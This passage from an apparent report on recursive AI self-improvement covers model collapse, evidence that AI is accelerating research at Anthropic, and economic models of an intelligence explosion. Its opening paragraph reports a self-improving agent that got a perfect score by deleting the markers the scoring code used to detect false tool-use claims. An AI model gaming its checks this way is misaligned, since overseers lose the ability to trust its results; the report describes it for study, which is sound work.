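The researchers gave runs that the checker flagged the base model's score, so those violations didn't inflate the results. In a self-improvement loop, undetected cheating would do more damage, because the next round would build on it. Zhang and colleagues saw a small example of cheating in such a loop when they asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used a tool. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring code used to detect those claims.

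A better scaffold helps a model use its abilities, but once the scaffold works well, the model's fixed weights limit further gains. Zhang and colleagues say their system could in principle rewrite its own training code and produce a new model, but they didn't try this because of the cost. Even SEAL's small updates are slow to test. Each set of notes takes 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate, so a round with 50 passages and five sets of notes per passage would take two to three hours if the tests ran one at a time.

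Loops that do update the weights also face model collapse, in which models get worse by training on the output of earlier models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained the next model on its output, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

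The main cause is that rare material disappears. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions some fact, and a model that exactly reproduces this frequency writes 1,000 new documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact, in which case the next model can't learn it. Each model also introduces errors, which build up over the generations.

The usual reply is that developers don't throw away their real data. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original text in each generation's training data, quality declined only slightly. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, went further and kept everything, so that each generation trained on the real data and all the synthetic data so far. For a simple linear model, they proved how the error grows. If E is the error after training on real data alone, then after n generations:

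error if new data replaces old = n × E

error if data accumulates ≤ (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × E

After ten generations, the error is 10E if new data replaces old, but at most 1.55E if data accumulates. With accumulation, the error never exceeds about 1.64E, however many generations follow. Accumulating data also prevented collapse in experiments with language models and image generators.

Model collapse is therefore avoidable, but avoiding it doesn't make a model better. AlphaGo Zero improved by training on data it generated entirely by itself because the search and the rules of Go added information that the network didn't have. A language model can also improve by training on its own output if a reliable check filters it, such as a test suite, a proof checker or an experiment. Without such a check, real data only slows or stops the decline.

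### Improving the ability to improve

The grade of the evidence depends on whether a system improves a component once, improves it repeatedly, or improves its own ability to make improvements. AlphaEvolve improved a kernel once, and Google used that kernel to train Gemini, so one-time improvement is shown at scale. Repeated improvement is shown in small systems, because AlphaGo Zero played only a board game and the Darwin Gödel Machine changed only a scaffold.

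I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion requires systems that improve their own ability to improve. Outside board games, the best evidence that systems can do this comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, which did better when improved agents made the next changes. This evidence gets the grade "shown in small systems", though it comes from one kind of task and an underlying model that stayed fixed. None of these experiments found gains that grew from round to round, so the claim that a self-improvement loop would accelerate rests on formal models.

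Some newer work tries to directly improve AI systems' ability to improve AI systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change its own rules for choosing which agents to build on, but *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) cites two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, and credits them with gains in more than one field. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a large supply of post-training tasks for teaching a model to train other models. Recursive self-improvement would occur if such a model trained its own successor and the successor was even better at training models.

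A stronger test would have an agent post-train a copy of its own underlying model, have the new model run the next round, and repeat this ten times. In a second set of runs with the same compute, the original agent would run every round. If models from the first set scored higher on tasks that no agent had seen, and their lead grew with every round, the system would be getting better at improving itself.

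## How much AI is speeding up research inside AI companies

Staff at AI companies already use the newest model to help build the next one, which is a version of the self-improvement loop with people in it. Its importance for a takeoff depends on how much sooner, if at all, better models arrive as a result.

The amount of code a company writes is easiest to count, but it is weak evidence because nobody knows how much an extra line of code contributes to a better model. Staff estimates of their own productivity cover the whole job, but people are bad at judging how productive they are. A controlled trial can establish that AI caused a difference, though only on the tasks in the trial, and often with tools that are out of date by the time the results appear. The rate at which a company's models improve is closest to what a takeoff scenario depends on, but it can also rise for reasons other than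 AI assistance.

### Eight times as much code

By May 2026, Claude was writing over 80% of Anthropic's code, but that share doesn't measure how much more work gets done. Output per engineer is a better guide, and Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. That output had been flat for the company's first four years. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer.

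Anthropic says the factor of eight almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025, and about as good by mid-2026. Engineers also use Claude for jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, it made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, but Anthropic didn't save that much work, because it wouldn't have assigned an engineer to those errors for that long.

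Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what eight times as much code implies for labour uplift. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and used a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas function:

research output = (code written)^0.5 × (other work done)^0.5

If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83. Every model in the note that METR (2026) published gave an uplift of more than two, even if AI helped only with code.

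The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, which Anthropic's own caveat puts in doubt. If eight times as much code is worth only three times as much, the uplift falls to 1.7. A commenter on Kwa's post also pointed out that AI might let a team test many more ideas without finding good ones any more often. In the extreme case, where the other half of the job is a strict bottleneck, researchers could spend all their time on that half if writing code took no time, but they could at most double their useful output. Kwa said that the conclusion was his own and that others at METR disagreed with it.

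### What staff say about their own productivity

Staff estimates have risen quickly. In November 2025, heavy users of Anthropic's models reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean of over 3x, according to a thread quoted in a LessWrong discussion started by the user wunan. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about 4x as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, on the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway. By October, the figure in informal polls was about 12x.

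Anthropic expected the true uplift in March to be somewhat below fourfold, though it found the overall claim plausible. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what the poll question had been and how long people had spent answering it. The post argued that if Anthropic regarded the poll as quick and low-effort, it should have said so. It also asked for precisely defined estimates from senior figures such as Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders. The full title explains the concern by adding that a real fourfold gain would radically shorten the author's timelines.

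The exact wording of the question matters because people can easily report how much AI speeds up one task instead of the whole project. Suppose a project used to take ten hours, five of them coding, and AI makes the coding ten times as fast. The project now takes five and a half hours, so the researcher works about 1.8 times as fast. Someone who remembers how quickly the code appeared might give a much higher number.

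METR (2026) published a survey in May that asked people how much AI had changed the value of their work. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group. METR suspects they had in mind its earlier finding that developers misjudged how much AI helped them. METR also looked at what some respondents had published and found early signs that the highest estimates were too high.

### The trial in which AI slowed developers down

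METR ran that earlier trial in 2025. Experienced developers worked on real software tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers thought AI had cut their time by about a fifth, so on average they misjudged its effect by 40 percentage points.

METR also gave a small set of the tasks to an AI agent working alone. The agent's code often passed every automated test but very rarely passed human review. A developer who accepted such code would have had to spend time fixing it.

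People argued about what the result meant for takeoff. In the LessWrong discussion of *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a commenter complained that people were explaining the slowdown away. The commenter wrote that a scenario like AI 2027 would not have led anyone to expect the slowdown, so people should at least keep track of the evidence that language models are less useful than they seem.

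That was fair at the time, but the trial is now out of date. METR called it a snapshot of early-2025 tools in one setting. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released early that year, could do software tasks that take people about an hour and a half, and a year later Claude Opus 4.6 could do ones that take 12 hours. The slowdown is no longer much evidence of how AI affects a developer's work. The 40-point error still matters because every staff poll depends on the same kind of judgement.

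METR's follow-up trial missed many of the tasks best suited to AI because developers expected more of AI by then and didn't want to do those tasks without it. Some of the most enthusiastic AI users didn't take part. If a developer's tasks would all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them and doesn't affect the rest, the true saving is 25%. But if the developer keeps all the tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

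METR's trial could no longer measure the effect of AI well, partly because developers had become unwilling to work without it. Lower pay may have contributed, since METR offered $50 an hour instead of the earlier $150, but METR concluded from interviews and surveys that higher expectations of AI were the main reason. According to METR, the missing data seemed to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error, but the problem will get worse as models improve.

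### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence on the pace of progress comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

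Anthropic shared with METR the scores of models it had not released and the date each became available to most of its staff. This information matters because a model can help build its successor long before the public hears of it. However, METR worked only from records and interviews. Brinsa notes that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

METR compared how fast the AECI scores of Anthropic's models grew before and after October 2025. The later growth was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval accounts for uncertainty in each model's score but not for METR's choices about the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave ratios from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9.

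When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this might be because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic also had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, so some of the change may be a return to a normal pace, though the unreleased models make a one-off jump less likely.

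METR based its judgement that progress had roughly doubled only partly on the benchmark. The team was not unanimous, and METR said it would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is also unclear how far the finding applies beyond well-specified tasks to more complex work.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration now. If the rate of progress has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the earlier rate. Anthropic staff disagreed about how much was due to AI. One told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far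 more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

In these accounts, AI helps people work faster but is still well short of doing the research itself. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life" that such contributions could come soon.

Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence. METR listed what it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it redacted such details because they could help other companies go faster. They might well, but outsiders could also use them to judge whether the acceleration was likely to continue. Even the redacted evidence wasn't decisive, since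 METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Other parts of the process call for some caution. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. These details show how much an outside assessor depends on the company it assesses, but they don't suggest that the finding is wrong.

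The finding still surprised people who had thought carefully about the question. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Anthropic's published estimates had been higher, at 1.5 or more when it released Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in a later document. Mowshowitz says METR's conclusion is consistent with OpenAI's public statements about its research. Those statements are weaker evidence than an outside assessment, and the estimate of two should not be applied to other companies, especially since the figure for all developers was 1.4.

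### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic had already set a threshold for this kind of change. Cotra explains that under the July 2026 version of its safety policy, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the change plausibly comes from AI automating that research. Because the threshold is based on the pace of progress, it covers the possibility that research could speed up a great deal before AI automates all of it. Earlier in the year, METR had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking that possibility.

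Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers its models up to 15 July. According to the technology news site SiliconANGLE, Anthropic judged that it had not met the threshold but was less confident of this than before. The private version of the report was less definite than the public one. Brinsa reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR thought the models might already have crossed the threshold but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

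The August report also described "Model 2", a model that Anthropic intended only for its own use. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, it was just 1.5 AECI points ahead of Claude Mythos 5, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. A company that builds models specifically for research could therefore speed up its self-improvement loop more than a general index such as AECI would suggest.

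In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concluded from METR's findings that the company had already crossed it. That conclusion doesn't necessarily follow, because METR compared recent progress with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much. If Anthropic's progress was especially slow for part of METR's comparison period, recent progress could be twice METR's baseline but less than twice the policy's.

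Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The statement is therefore partly a forecast and does not independently confirm METR's measurement.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour uplift

Cotra's estimate that a doubling of progress takes a labour uplift of about ten comes from a short calculation.

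Cotra first separates software from hardware, since both contribute to the growth of effective compute. Suppose chips used to contribute one unit of progress a year and software two. To double the total from three units to six while chips still contribute one, software must contribute five, which is 2.5 times as much as before. If chips and software had contributed equally, software progress would have to triple. Cotra's range was about 2.5 to 3 times, which she widened to between 2 and 3 because METR's estimate is uncertain and AI may not have caused all of the change.

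The next step allows for experiments. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and AI hasn't given them more chips. Cotra assumed that labour and experiment compute matter about equally:

software progress = labour^0.5 × (experiment compute)^0.5

If experiment compute stays the same, labour must rise by the square of the increase in software progress. A 2.5-fold increase therefore requires 6.25 times as much labour, and Cotra's range of 2- to 3-fold requires 4 to 9 times as much.

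Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Before AI helped much, companies made up for this by hiring more people and buying more chips. They are still adding both at about the old rate, so AI has to supply the rest of the effort needed. Cotra concluded that the uplift must now be above her range of 4 to 9, and suggested about ten. For example, if the extra progress so far has made further improvements 1.3 times as hard to find, research effort must rise by another factor of 1.3, and labour by the square of that, or about 1.7. This takes the uplift from 6.25 to 10.6.

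The whole calculation fits in one formula, where a is the exponent on labour:

labour uplift = (increase in software progress × increase in difficulty)^(1/a)

Starting from this example, the table changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Value in the example | Alternative values | Resulting labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent on labour | 0.5 | 0.7 or 0.3 | 5.4 or 51 |
| Speed-up in overall progress | 2 | 1.3 or 3 | 3.6 or 27 |
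| Increase in difficulty | 1.3 | 1 or 1.6 | 6.3 or 16 |
| Software's share of earlier progress | Two-thirds | Four-fifths or half | 8.6 or 15 |

The exponent on labour affects the answer most over these ranges, and it is also one of the hardest inputs to measure. Someone who thinks experiments limit research progress will choose a low exponent. With a low exponent, a modest uplift could not have doubled progress, so they must either conclude that AI has sped up researchers enormously or doubt that AI labour caused the doubling.

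Cotra's model may also leave out part of AI's contribution, because it treats experiment compute as something AI can't affect. But AI can make experiment code run faster, as in Anthropic's training-code test. If AI let researchers run 1.5 times as many experiments on the same chips, the uplift needed in the example would fall from 10.6 to about 7.

The result depends nearly as much on the measured speed-up as on the exponent. If the measured speed-up were 1.3, which METR would not have found surprising, researchers would need to be less than four times as fast. "About ten" is therefore a reasonable central guess within a very wide range, as Cotra acknowledges. She notes that it is close to the factor of twelve from the staff polls, but METR treats those polls as very loose evidence. The match adds little support because the calculation could have given anything from four to fifty.

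Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to letting each researcher live through ten days for every day that passes in the outside world. Giving each researcher nine colleagues would usually achieve less, because ten people rarely get ten times as much valuable work done as one. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved a tenfold uplift by hiring any number of people.

The same formulas can run in the other direction, to show how much faster overall progress should be if an estimate of labour uplift is right. Using the values from the example, but ignoring the increase in difficulty, gives:

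| Estimate of labour uplift | Size | Implied speed-up in overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| Todd's estimate, spring 2026 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Heavy users at Anthropic, November 2025 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Kwa's calculation from code output | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Anthropic's poll, March 2026 | 4 | 1.7 |
| Informal polls at Anthropic, October 2026 | 12 | 2.6 |

The last figure drops to about 2.1 if research has become 1.3 times as hard. So the staff estimates are not absurd, even though people tend to overrate themselves. The table also shows why the March poll worried Redwood Research, since a true fourfold uplift would already have been a large acceleration.

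### A faster pace or a rising one

The evidence from Anthropic supports the top grade this report gave earlier to the claim that AI speeds up AI research. The best estimate of the speedup at Anthropic is a factor of two on well-specified tasks, but the exact figure and how much of it is due to AI depend heavily on judgement.

METR's main estimate compares one rate of progress before October 2025 with one rate afterwards, so it can't show whether the speed-up will compound. If progress stays at twice its old rate, Anthropic will make as much progress each year as it used to make in two, and the line on the graph will be steeper but still straight. If the speed-up compounds, the rate might reach four times its old level next year and eight times the year after.

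In the staff figures, labour uplift rose from two to twelve in eleven months, but the questions and the people answering them changed, so the true rise may have been much smaller. If Cotra is right that uplift has to keep growing just to offset the growing difficulty of research, even a large rise would be compatible with a steady pace of progress. A better test of whether the pace is still rising would compare the growth in AECI scores from October 2025 to April 2026 with growth over the next six months. But METR's interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8 even with the whole year's data, so it would take many more model releases, or the evidence that Anthropic redacted, to settle the question.

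## Whether a self-improvement loop would keep accelerating

Nobody can yet tell from Anthropic's record whether its progress is still speeding up, so forecasts of what a self-improvement loop would do rely on formal models. Most of these models use an equation from growth economics in which better AI does more research, but research gets harder as the easy ideas run out.

### The standard model

Let A be the quality of AI software and E the research effort. In the simplest version A measures efficiency, so doubling A means that AI can do the same work with half the computing power. Leaving out constants, software improves at this speed:

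dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ determines how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if λ is 0.5, they make it 1.4 times as fast. The exponent β determines how quickly ideas get harder to find, which is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate unless research effort rises to make up for it. So far, companies have raised it by hiring people and buying chips. Once AI does all the research, effort rises by itself, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. E is then proportional to A, which gives:

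growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up as software improves if λ is larger than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort, which is roughly the number of times software quality doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because each doubling of research then produces more than a doubling of the AI workforce.

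Chan and colleagues used λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of estimates from three fields of AI. With these values, the growth rate is proportional to A^0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4 months and the ninth about two weeks. All nine take about 17 months, and by then the growth rate is more than ten times its starting value. With λ = 0.8 and β = 1.0, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, and the same nine doublings take more than six years.

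A λ of 1.40 is a problem, though, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists normally use λ to represent duplicated effort and the difficulty of coordinating a larger group, which is why *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives it a maximum of 1. The high value probably comes from limited data. A field's average growth rate helps to estimate r but is little help in estimating λ and β separately, so many pairs of values fit equally well.

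This matters because λ − β equals λ × (1 − 1/r). For a given r above 1, a lower λ therefore means a slower acceleration. The table keeps the first doubling at 4.5 months:

| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 82% | 23 months |
| 0.60 | 0.43 | 1.39 | 89% | 37 months |
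| 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 115% | Never |

Keeping r the same and reducing λ to 1 adds six months. Reducing λ to 0.6, the value in a model from the research organisation Forethought, more than doubles the time. The length of the first doubling matters just as much, because every later doubling scales with it. Forethought has used or cited figures of about three to eight months for the first doubling, which would change Chan and colleagues' 17 months to between 11 and 30.

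Notation also differs between papers. Ord uses r for 1 + λ − β, the power to which A is raised once E is proportional to A. His r is above 1 exactly when the ratio λ/β is, but the two values can differ. Both are 1.39 for Chan and colleagues' values, but for λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, the ratio is 1.2 and Ord's r is 1.05.

### What the estimates of r can support

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast a field's software improved with how fast its research effort grew. If effort doubled every twelve months and software efficiency doubled every eight, r would be 1.5.

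The estimates that Chan and colleagues used come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who measured effort by counting the people who published papers in each field. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above 1. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so in those fields the data are consistent with either acceleration or a slowdown.

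The best data come from the chess engine Stockfish, whose developers record how many tests they run and how much each change improves its play. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* used these data to estimate r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. That is slightly below the 1 needed for a loop to accelerate, although the true value could be above 1. Epoch AI also found medians above 1 for four other kinds of software, but gave them less weight because each relied on a single average growth rate. For the whole US economy, r is only about 0.3. Software therefore looks more favourable to a self-improvement loop than the economy as a whole, but it is unclear whether its r is high enough for the loop to accelerate.

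All the estimates for AI also come from years in which researchers gained access to many more chips each year. Some of the progress attributed to extra researchers came from extra hardware, or from algorithms that work well only at large scale. The stock of chips would be roughly fixed during a software intelligence explosion, so Chan and colleagues expect r to be lower than the historical estimates.

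As a rough correction, suppose labour and compute for experiments contribute equally to research and both grew at the same rate, so that half of the measured progress came from compute. With compute fixed, r would be half as large. The central estimates would fall from 1.2–1.9 to 0.6–0.95, and none of them would support acceleration.

Other errors probably push the estimates down. Chan and colleagues point out that most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, such as better scaffolds. The standard model may also undervalue gains in ability, because even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace a brilliant one.

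Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) tried to correct for errors in both directions, starting from an estimate for computer vision:

| Adjustment | Estimate of r afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 1.4 |
| Efficiency gains can also produce more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Estimates leave out improvements after pretraining | 4.0 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3.0 |
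| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to design algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Good ideas become scarcer by 2030 | 1.2 |

The final figure is close to 1 and depends heavily on judgement. Forethought doubled its starting estimate to allow for more capable AI, and based that adjustment on small machine learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Without that one adjustment, the figure would be about 0.6. Forethought gives a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and a 60% chance that progress would accelerate at first.

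### Can more researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

Halving r assumed a middle case, in which extra labour partly makes up for missing compute. Researchers might do better by designing cleverer experiments and running them on small models. They might do much worse if an idea can be tested only in a large training run and no chips are available for one.

To find out, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and compute between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per employee. The value of σ changes what an explosion requires when the number of chips is fixed:

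| Value of σ | Relationship between labour and compute | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Each can largely replace the other | λ is larger than β |
| Exactly 1 | Each can partly replace the other | λ × labour's share is larger than β |
| Below 1 | Research needs both | β is negative, so ideas get easier to find |

If β were negative, a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion without help from AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, so an estimate of σ below 1 would be strong evidence against an explosion driven by software alone.

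They got opposite answers from two versions of their model. When they counted raw compute, σ was 2.58, because compute had become much cheaper relative to wages and companies had bought much more of it per employee. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers contribute nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments.

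It is unclear which version is right. Counting experiments seems more realistic, because an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, but the data for it are worse. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, and they assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. This assumption in effect fixes the number of large experiments, which they needed to measure. The ratio is also in doubt, since *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

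The usual reply to the pessimistic result is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) notes that better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient. If doubling A doubled both the number of researchers and the number of useful experiments, neither would become a bottleneck. An explosion would then require only that λ is larger than β, whatever the value of σ.

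Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic version rules out this possibility. A company with better algorithms uses them to train a more capable model, so an experiment close to that model's scale needs as much compute as before. The company could avoid the problem for a while by keeping its models at the same level of ability and using less and less compute to train them. It would then have more AI researchers of the same quality at a lower cost, and could later use them to develop smarter ones.

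AI researchers might also get better at predicting large-scale results from small experiments. A one-off improvement wouldn't change the conditions in the table, but continual improvement would, because researchers would keep getting more useful experiments out of each chip. Scaling laws already allow some predictions of this kind. Whether AI could extend them to new training methods is one of the most important unknowns in this debate.

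### The time each cycle takes

An improvement to pretraining helps only once a company has trained a new model with it. In the standard model, there is no such delay, and every improvement speeds up research as soon as someone finds it. Ord examined how the delay, called the generation time, affects an intelligence explosion.

In the standard model with r above 1, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, as in Yudkowsky's 1996 argument. With Chan and colleagues' values, the doublings take 19 months in total, at which point software quality in the model becomes infinite. Nobody expects this to happen, and Chan and colleagues say the model breaks down before then. But the same mathematics produces the near-vertical curves in many descriptions of an explosion.

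Ord proved that with separate generations, growth becomes vertical only if the generation times shrink towards zero fast enough to have a finite sum and the improvements add up to more than any fixed limit. Generation times that halve each time, like the doubling times in Yudkowsky's example, have a finite sum. Generation times of 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year and so on also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit. If there is some minimum generation time, growth can't become vertical, however large the improvement in each generation.

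Chan and colleagues' numbers can illustrate the difference. Suppose that improvements add to research effort only when a new model arrives, and that this happens every three months, about the length of a frontier training run. Software quality starts at 1:

| Months after full automation | Improvements help immediately | Improvements help every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 12 | 13 | 5.2 |
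| 18 | 1,900 | 18 |
| 24 | Infinite since month 19 | 109 |

The delay makes a large difference by month 18, but it doesn't stop the acceleration. In the right-hand column, software improves by a factor of 1.4 in the first generation and 2.7 in the eighth. Ord calls this kind of growth super-exponential but not singular, and argues it is the more realistic of the two. A hundredfold improvement within two years could still be enough for a very disruptive takeoff.

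Companies can shorten the cycle by fine-tuning existing models or speeding up training, but efficiency gains used to shorten a training run can't also be used to train a better model. Forethought tested a version of its model of self-improvement with this trade-off, and its overall conclusions hardly changed.

Ord expects some minimum generation time to remain, because quick cycles, such as rewriting a scaffold, soon run out of gains. Growth would then speed up while companies were shortening the cycle, continue as a fast exponential once they couldn't shorten it further, and level off as software approached its limits. He suggests that governments require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

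### How large and how fast an explosion could be

Knowing that r is slightly above or below 1 isn't enough to predict how much progress an explosion would produce. That also depends on how much research speeds up when AI first takes over and how much room software has to improve. Forethought (2025) estimated both.

Forethought imagined a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Researchers' overall estimates in a small survey implied that software progress would become about 10 times as fast, and a simple economic formula gave 15. Forethought used a range of 2 to 32 for this speed-up, with a median of 8, partly because earlier AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

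The remaining room for improvement is much harder to estimate. Forethought assumed that training the first fully automated researcher would take 10^28 operations, compared with about 10^24 for a human lifetime of learning. It then guessed how far an ideal learning system could surpass the brain, for example by using better data. In total, it allowed for efficiency to improve by a factor of 10^6 to 10^16.

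| Overall AI progress at the recent rate | Chance that it happens within one year | Chance that it happens within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

Forethought assumes that software and hardware contributed equally to recent AI progress. Fitting three years of overall progress into one year with software alone therefore requires six years' worth of software progress in that year. Forethought thinks 30 years of progress in one year is out of reach without a major change in how AI works. It describes the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and warns against taking the exact numbers seriously.

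Showing that r is below 1 would rule out a runaway explosion but not a fast takeoff, because the initial speed-up can still produce a burst of progress. Suppose software quality had been doubling every three months, full automation initially makes progress eight times as fast, and r is 0.8. With Forethought's median value for how well researchers work in parallel, and ignoring any limit on software, quality would double about 19 times in the first year instead of the usual four. That is nearly five years of progress at the old rate, even though progress slows throughout the year.

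This result depends on the eightfold speed-up, which nobody has observed. If a shortage of chips limited the initial speed-up to a factor of two, the same calculation would give only about seven doublings in the first year.

### Whether the loop can already sustain itself

Full automation isn't necessary for a loop to accelerate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists first published in July 2026, defines self-sustaining acceleration as AI speeding up its own progress without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. It occurs when:

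return to research × gain in research effort from more capable AI × gain in capability from better algorithms > 1

Each term gives the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The economists put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had each been growing roughly threefold a year. They used 6.5 for the effect of better algorithms on capability, which means that a threefold rise in efficiency adds about seven points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The condition then holds if one extra point on the index, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, raises research effort by at least 15%.

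The economists' best estimate for recent years is that AI's labour uplift grew by 9% for each point that models' scores rose. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than a model from February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold labour uplift, which is about 9% per point over those 16 points. The uplift would have had to be roughly tenfold to reach the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. The economists conclude that AI progress has not reached that threshold yet, but that the feedback is getting stronger.

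The gap between 9% and 15% makes this conclusion look more secure than it is. The same paper cites a newer estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort still grew threefold, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. If labour and compute matter equally, however, a fourfold labour uplift only doubles research effort, which would reduce the estimate to about 4% per point, below either threshold.

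In a note for METR, two of the economists call the calculation "very loose" and say they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration". Their model doesn't require AI to do every research task, which makes it more useful than the standard model for tracking what companies are doing now.

### Accelerations that fizzle out

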